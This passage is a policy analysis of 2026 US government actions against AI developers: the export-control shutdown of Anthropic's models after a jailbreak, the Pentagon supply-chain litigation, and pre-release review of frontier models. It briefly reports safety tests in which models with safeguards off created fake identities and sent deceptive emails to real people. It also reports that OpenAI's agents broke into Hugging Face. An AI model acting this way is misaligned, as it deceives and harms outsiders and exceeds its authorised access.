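The last two criteria favor the officials. On this scale, a simple technique is more dangerous than a difficult one, other things being equal. Anthropic repeatedly stressed the technique's simplicity as reassurance, and Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris also found it easy. Press coverage soon made the technique public as well. Moussouris's view that nobody could properly fix the problem would also count against Anthropic, because assessors may raise the level when a jailbreak has no near-term remedy.

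None of this matters if the capability gain is zero, and on the published evidence it was. The scale measures what a jailbreak has already unlocked, so the officials' concern about what it might unlock next could not raise the score. For a higher score, they would have needed to show one output that GPT-5.5 could not produce.

Anthropic wrote this draft after the dispute, and the rule that stops the scoring at zero settles that dispute in Anthropic's favor. Amazon helped draft it, which makes this less suspicious. The moving baseline is a more serious problem, because whenever a rival releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models score as less severe even though attackers have become more capable overall.

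### Whether hostile services would have used it

A foreign intelligence service would plausibly want a better way to find software flaws. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. It is less clear whether such a service would have used this technique on this model.

Press summaries of the reported Chinese involvement disagree on what the government suspected. According to Nolan, it suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), it suspected that the group had accessed Mythos 5. The difference matters because someone with access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would have little need to jailbreak Fable 5, and repairing Fable 5 would not stop them.

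A foreign intelligence service would also have good reasons to avoid Fable 5. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days and searches it for misuse, so a spy who used the model would show an American company which systems interested him. He could run an open-weight model on his own computers instead. Lewis thinks at least four other countries can hack as well as the United States, or nearly as well, and notes that China recently announced programs with Mythos-like results.

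But Mythos doesn't have to be unique to be worth having. Lewis also cites estimates that it does in hours what other tools do in weeks, and a service with a long list of targets would value that speed. Hostile interest in Mythos is therefore very plausible, much more so than hostile interest in a bypass that made Fable 5 do what GPT-5.5 already did.

### Whether the order could deny it

The order, as Lutnick wrote it, would have been easy to evade. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that software can disguise a user's location and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers to a foreigner. Christakis adds that the order covered a French or British engineer protecting a power grid but not an American cybercriminal.

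The shutdown denied the models to everyone, including anyone using a disguised location or a borrowed account. This made it a far more effective security measure than the order itself. It may well have been what officials wanted, since they had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely.

The order denied attackers only one tool among several. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. Moussouris accepts that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inconvenienced Chinese developers, but she writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that they carried on with other models. If every model in Anthropic's test could produce the worrying output, the government could make that output unavailable only by restricting all of them, which was impossible because one was Chinese.

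The finding gives even less support for restricting Mythos 5. Amazon had got past the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic was offering it only to selected partners. A flaw in Fable 5's classifiers gave officials no reason to worry about who those partners were, though they may have had other reasons.

### What the shutdown cost

The critics' main complaint was that the order took good tools from the people who repair software. Finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it, so a company that can't find its own flaws remains vulnerable to anyone who can. Stamos and others also feared that, in the longer term, developers who expected punishment when a model was good at finding flaws might remove that ability, and defenders everywhere would lose it.

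Losing Fable 5 probably had little immediate effect on security teams. It had been out for three days and often refused to do security work, so few can have depended on it. The signers of the open letter themselves mention that its oversensitive guardrails were "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because Anthropic's partners were using it to repair critical software and went two weeks without it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired in that time.

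Ordinary customers lost a product they had only just started using for other purposes. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5.

The order has ended, but users are still worse off because the new classifier sends more routine programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris points out that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so those with the least security expertise have to work with the more restricted version.

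### The "kill switch" argument

European politicians took the shutdown as proof that Washington could turn off their technology at will. The French legislator Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States, and Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty. Elly Rostoum of CEPA said the lesson for allied governments was that the United States can use access to AI as a lever of foreign policy.

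Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, had himself criticized the order's treatment of allies, but he thinks the "kill switch" reading is wrong. Americans lost the models too, which would be strange if the order were meant as an attack on allies, and the government's first request would have removed the models for everyone. Export control was the strongest legal tool that officials could use immediately, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

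He is persuasive about the motive for the shutdown, but the way the government ended it is harder to fit into his account. When Lutnick eased the controls on June 26, only American organizations got Mythos 5 back. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to international partners, so allied defenders, who had lost the model along with everyone else, had to wait longer to get it back.

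The motive also matters less to a hospital in Lyon than Christakis's argument suggests, because its model would have stopped working that Friday whether or not Lutnick was thinking about France. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and objects mainly to some Europeans' conclusion that they would be better off without such models. European banks and hospitals need the models to find flaws before attackers do.

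### The pull toward Chinese models

Customers who fear another shutdown can switch to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. Many of the best are Chinese. Competitors quickly saw the opportunity, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

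They call these releases responses to American policy. The advertising probably was, but frontier models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have been preparing GLM-5.2 well before Lutnick wrote his letter. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. That shift had been under way for more than a year before June. The order gave customers another reason to switch, but many were already switching, and these figures can't show how many did so because of the order.

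### Over-control, under-control and encryption

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, places the June order in a longer history. Controlling too little gives adversaries technology they can use against the government, while controlling too much deprives its own companies of the revenue that pays for their next products and sends foreign buyers to other suppliers, who then improve. He thinks hawks underestimate the harm of controlling too much and doves the harm of controlling too little. He also doubts that developers can ever offer a permanent technical fix, a doubt that fairly applies to Anthropic's classifier. He prefers to "run faster" than the competition, but that doesn't settle how an official should respond to a jailbreak at short notice.

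Encryption is one of his examples and the closest precedent for the June order. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it at home. Moussouris recalls that browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption as a result, which made data easy to steal. She thinks the new classifier repeats this mistake, because the company is responding to the government's worry about foreign attackers by making its product worse for defenders.

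She gives a more recent example from her own work. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered the urgent information security teams need to share during an attack. She helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work, which took years.

The comparison with encryption supports the critics' point about harm to defenders, but it is a poor match for a hosted model in two ways. People can copy encryption software, so the government could never recall a strong version once it was abroad, whereas Anthropic recalled Fable 5 worldwide in under five hours. Weak encryption also stayed in products long after they had shipped, but Anthropic can loosen an oversensitive classifier on its servers for every customer at once.

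Encryption also mostly protects its user and doesn't help them break into other systems. A model that finds security flaws can help with both defense and attack, so the government had a more direct reason to care who was using Fable 5 than who was using a web browser with strong encryption. Americans also lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, whereas in the 1990s they could still use the strong version of the browser.

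The precedent fits Kimi K2.7 much better, because people outside the United States can already run their own copies of it and Lutnick has no company to send a letter to.

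## Other powers governments use on AI developers

The June letter was the second time in four months that the government had used a national-security power against Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws on what the military may buy. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In June, officials could also have considered sanctions law, an order on foreign technology or a published export rule, each of which would have worked quite differently from a private letter.

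### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in fall 2025 for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

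Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable" but that he had other vendors who would never claim a veto over his department. That was a fair position for a defense secretary, and it would have justified buying from one of them. Instead, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while the second implies that the department needs it.

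Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump issued his order to federal agencies the next afternoon, and about an hour later Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on March 3.

### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. To do so, he must find a risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system, determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. A company can challenge an exclusion in federal district court.

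The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines a supply chain risk similarly, but its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges must be filed directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice.

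Neither statute gives the Pentagon control over ordinary customers, so a hospital or a foreign bank could keep using Claude. Even defense contractors kept some freedom under section 3252. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists assurances that government lawyers gave the California court, including that contractors could still use Claude for other work. They could also use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

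The June letter, by contrast, left the Pentagon free to buy from Anthropic but restricted customers with no connection to the government. The March measures were still a substantial penalty. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that they would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took effect.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252.

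The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was then negotiating the contract with Amodei. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

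Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only concern specific to Anthropic was whether officials could trust it. Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, not open arguments over contract terms. She also thought the official reasons were a pretext, and the timing supports this view. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael also doesn't seem to have expected the company to sabotage the government's weapons, since he emailed Amodei about a new contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and said, "I think we are very close here."

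The government did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute supported it. Judge Lin allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Her reasoning on notice could matter for a future export-control letter. She held that unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must warn a domestic company before labeling it a national security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, and constitutional claims are among the few that ECRA still allows. But Lutnick would have had a better case for urgency than Hegseth did, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and officials had learned of Amazon's finding only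 the day before. Hegseth had been arguing with Anthropic about contract terms for months.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. It compared "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

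The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, describes both sides' reasoning in detail. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", so a supplier that forbids certain uses can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are admirable.

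Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as also holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during oral argument in May. That description is accurate, but it applies equally to the competing models the Pentagon was willing to buy.

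Henderson thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The majority has a decent textual argument. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not want to require malice throughout. Henderson's reading still seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", and most commercial software comes with terms that forbid some uses. If those terms are enough, the Pentagon could exclude almost any software supplier it had a contract dispute with.

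The statutes' different wording explains only part of the conflict between the courts. Katsas also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Constitution, while Lin had found two constitutional violations in the same March decision. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation, so it can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713 even though Lin found the section 3252 designation unlawful.

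On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements showed which threats it had in mind, though he accepts that such statements do not settle a case.

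In the newest analysis, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20), Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to do this, but they are weak evidence for "probably" because full-court rehearings are rare. The petition was still pending when he wrote.

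### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can block or regulate many kinds of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC, usually writes and enforces the detailed rules.

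IEEPA has a large advantage over the export rules for controlling hosted models because it can cover services. OFAC already forbids American companies to provide certain cloud-based services to Russia, such as software for managing a business or designing products. If the government wanted to stop Anthropic from serving customers in Russia, OFAC could do the same without having to show that a chat with Fable 5 exports technology.

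But IEEPA is also subject to the Berman Amendment, the exemption for informational materials that Legion invoked in its lawsuit. The President may not use the statute to restrict trade in such materials, even indirectly. When Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service, in 2020, Judge Carl Nichols blocked a ban on new downloads hours before it was due to take effect. He found that the videos and pictures people shared on TikTok were probably informational materials, and that the ban regulated them at least indirectly.

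The exemption is harder to apply to an AI answer. The answer often reads like part of a book, but it doesn't exist until the customer asks for it, and Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's version of the exemption is for "preexisting" materials. Anthropic could reply that the model already exists, and that a government can't avoid the amendment by stopping people from writing something instead of stopping them from sending it. A court could reasonably rule either way, so officials would have replaced the dispute over exports with one over speech.

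Officials would also have been using IEEPA soon after the Supreme Court struck down, in February, the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the major questions doctrine as central to that decision and notes that Legion invoked it against the June letter. The ruling would probably have weakened an order blocking a service less, since IEEPA expressly allows blocking transactions. But OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so officials would have had to adapt a tool built for public sanctions programs.

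### The technology supply-chain order

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA in 2019. It declares an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in the information and communications technology that Americans use. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving technology from companies that those adversaries own, control or direct. In 2024, the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

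The order is meant to protect Americans from foreign technology, so it did not suit Lutnick's aim of keeping foreigners from using American technology. To use it against Anthropic, Commerce would have needed to explain how Fable 5 exposed American networks to a foreign adversary. Commerce could perhaps have said that hostile services would use the model to attack those networks. But the order tells officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries, which makes it a weak basis for cutting off customers in Canada and France.

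It would fit a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 much better, because Commerce could at least restrict American companies' dealings with its developer. But that would only protect Americans from a Chinese product, and foreign hackers would keep using the model.

### A published control

The 0Y521 classification, which Mayer Brown suggests for AI models, is the closest public alternative to the letter. BIS uses it for items not yet on its control list that would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Departments of Defense and State have to agree. BIS then publishes a description of the item, and anyone exporting something that fits the description needs a license for every country except Canada. The classification lasts a year, with limited extensions, while officials work out a permanent control.

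BIS has used this category for AI before. In January 2020, it added certain software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images, and the control took effect on publication. So a published rule can be quick once officials know what they want to control.

In June they apparently didn't know. To describe Fable 5 by its capabilities, BIS would have needed a test for dangerous hacking ability, and that test might also have covered GPT-5.5 or a model OpenAI was about to release. Naming Fable 5 would have made the rule look like a public version of the letter. A 0Y521 rule also wouldn't have settled the dispute about hosted models, since it controls exports of an item and doesn't change what counts as an export. Such a rule also comes from ECRA, so a company would have had almost as little chance of challenging it in court.

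### China's control on recommendation algorithms

China has used a published list to similar effect. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's commerce and science ministries added technology for personalized recommendations based on data analysis to their catalogue of technologies that need an export license. The new entry plainly covered the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, though the catalogue named no company. Any sale that included the algorithm now needed Beijing's approval, and ByteDance said it would comply.

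Unlike the US action in June, China's 2020 control in practice restricted handing the algorithm to an American buyer, not showing Americans its output. Americans kept watching videos the algorithm chose for them, and China did not require a license for each viewer. China's regulations cover technical services as well as transfers of patents and trade secrets, so on paper they are at least as broad as the EAR. If Lutnick had taken China's approach, Anthropic would have needed permission to sell Fable 5 itself to a company in Toronto, but not to answer that company's questions.

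### Why officials would choose the letter

The table compares the American instruments as they would apply to a company like Anthropic.

| Instrument | Speed | Publicity | Breadth | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Same day | Private, though the press obtained the June letter within days | One company; in June, every foreign person and destination | Very narrow: constitutional claims and clear excess of power |
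| Section 3252 designation | Days in Anthropic's case | Notice to the company and to Congress | Suppliers to sensitive military systems | Ordinary district court |
| Section 4713 designation | Days if the agency claims urgency; otherwise the company gets to respond first | Notice to the company | Government purchases and contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| IEEPA sanctions | Fast once the President has declared an emergency | Normally published | Dealings with a foreign interest, including services, but not informational materials | Ordinary courts, which have blocked such orders |
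| Executive Order 13873 | Usually months for a single company | Commerce publishes final decisions | Technology linked to a foreign adversary | Ordinary courts; a poor fit for exports |
| 0Y521 classification | Immediate on publication, after Defense and State agree | Published | Everyone exporting the described item, except to Canada | About as narrow as for the letter |

On the afternoon of June 12, officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that evening, and Lutnick could finish a letter on his own. A supply-chain designation could have been ready within days, but no private customer would have lost access to Fable 5 because of it. Sanctions would have required the President to declare a new emergency or broaden an existing one, and Anthropic could have invoked the Berman Amendment against them. To issue a 0Y521 rule, Commerce would have needed two other departments to agree and would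 have had to define the danger publicly.

Rozenshtein contrasts the letter, which had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", with what he calls the government's legally dubious supply-chain designation. He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, so he had no obvious reason to be generous to the government. But he wrote three days after the letter arrived, before its text became public and made the framework look weaker. Still, the comparison shows why government lawyers might have felt fairly comfortable with a letter, because Commerce had sent many such letters to chip companies and a judge had already blocked Hegseth's measures once.

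The letter was also the easiest of these measures to withdraw. Lutnick could do so without a hearing or anyone else's signature, which let him offer to withdraw it in return for commitments during the negotiation. By contrast, Hegseth's designation was still in court more than eight months after he signed it.

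## What developers agree to in voluntary review

Officials can use all of these powers without a company's consent. Since 2024 they have also asked developers for access to new models before release, which they had no clear power to demand. Both sides call this voluntary, and legally it is, because a developer that declines breaks no rule. After June 12, it became much harder to judge whether a developer can decline without suffering for it.

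### The CAISI agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so neither company had to wait for the institute's results or act on them.

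The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept the arrangement. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the figure doesn't show how many models CAISI saw in advance.

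Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing Fable 5 with its classifiers off shows what an attacker would gain by defeating them, which is much closer to what worried officials in June. Tests with the classifiers on mostly measure how good the classifiers are.

This kind of testing carries risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports on July tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors, but a developer that hands over a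 model without these safeguards is trusting the tester to contain it.

When a developer signs with CAISI, evaluators from across the government may take part in testing its model through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. Some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. The only response to a bad result that NIST mentions is "voluntary product improvements". It announced no pass mark and no power to delay a launch, and it did not explain whether CAISI may share its findings with BIS, which is part of the same department.

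### What the June 2 order added

In its May announcement, NIST had called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Four weeks later, Trump gave the leading roles in his new framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). He required them only to consult Commerce. Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, review would go roughly like this:

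1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

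The 30-day limit on government access was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners before public release, so a developer could give officials the full 30 days and then sell only to approved customers for months without violating the order.

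Because the benchmark is classified, it is hard for a developer to know whether its model will be covered. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. The secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on a published hacking test. But officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The arrangement was also awkward for Anthropic because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which the company was fighting in court.

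The order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, and precautions against insider theft in exchange for access. These protections matter a great deal to a company whose unreleased model may be its most valuable asset. The order does not specify what happens if the model does badly in review. Officials might ask for fixes, a delay, or a smaller group of first customers, and the developer could in principle refuse all three.

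Section 3(c), which disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, was supposed to reassure developers. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. Both the May draft and the signed order rule out that kind of approval requirement.

This clause protects developers less than it seems to. It prevents officials from using this section of the order to create a licensing system, but it doesn't stop them from using another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including Commerce's power to require export licenses. It also denies anyone the right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick could therefore impose a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

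### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials had 60 days to design the framework, and OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before they had finished. By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said this cooperation began before Anthropic's shutdown.

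In the last week of June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

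The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the "critical" level in its own safety rules, but added that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

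The preview began on Friday, June 26, the same day that Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. About 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one. OpenAI said publicly that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it told the government only as a courtesy. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback, and that the government had approved the first customers.

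Only approved companies could use GPT-5.6 at first, and each needed an account representative at OpenAI. They had access through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, even though OpenAI said Terra performed comparably to GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. OpenAI reported cyber gains for all three models, so officials may have had a reason to include Terra, but they never gave one publicly.

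In the post announcing the preview, OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It was complying with the request for now because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The government told OpenAI that it supported a wider launch as long as further testing raised no concerns. General release came on July 9, after 13 days, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

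### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, and it had good evidence for this. Officials sent it no letter and cited no statute, and no published account mentions a threat. OpenAI was already showing them the model before June 12, so fear of the Anthropic order can't explain why it started. It had its own reason to cooperate, since it wanted a say in a framework that would govern its future launches. OpenAI also criticized the process in its launch announcement, which it might not have done if it had felt it had no choice.

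On the day the preview began, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks. Altman had just spoken to the man who signed the order against it, who could have sent OpenAI a similar letter that same afternoon. If OpenAI had refused, it would have been launching, over officials' objections, a model they compared to Mythos, and Altman knew how quickly the export controls had followed when Anthropic kept its models running. OpenAI's remark about the "strongest path to broader availability" also suggests that it did not feel free to release the model to everyone that Friday, since doing so would have been the strongest path.

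OpenAI's cooperation was most likely only partly voluntary. It would probably have shown officials the model and staggered the launch anyway. But it hadn't planned to let them approve each customer and didn't like the arrangement, and it is hard to see why it would have agreed if refusing had carried no risk.

Critics called the result a licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said the government was repurposing existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". That describes the Anthropic letter better than the OpenAI request, which relied on no legal power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency. His description fits the OpenAI case well. OpenAI arguably had less protection than an applicant for an export license, because it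 was not owed the explanation that BIS must give when it refuses a license.

### The August framework

The order required officials to finish the framework by August 1. On August 3, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some other companies at the White House. Everything outsiders know about its terms comes from people briefed on those meetings.

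Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports several additions to the June order, under which a covered frontier model is now a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The NSA's benchmark may supply the missing detail, but it is classified, so companies that haven't seen it can't use it to determine their obligations.

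According to Nolan, officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, not versions from partway through training. This lets the government test nearly the same product that customers will use. But any serious problem then turns up when the developer has finished its work and may have announced a launch date, when a delay hurts most. Officials from several agencies would do the review together, so a developer may not know whose objection counts.

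The companies would have to keep the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, it may be the most burdensome condition, because developers use their newest models internally to write code and do research. But the limit also has a safety argument behind it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. A review of only what customers will receive would miss that kind of danger.

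The framework leaves out open models, and it reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. It makes sense not to restrict a model that anyone can already copy, but this doesn't explain why officials wouldn't want to see one beforehand. The developer can change its mind only until it publishes the weights, so review before release arguably matters most for open models.

Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. American developers of open models avoid a 30-day wait, which could help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

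### The decision not to publish it

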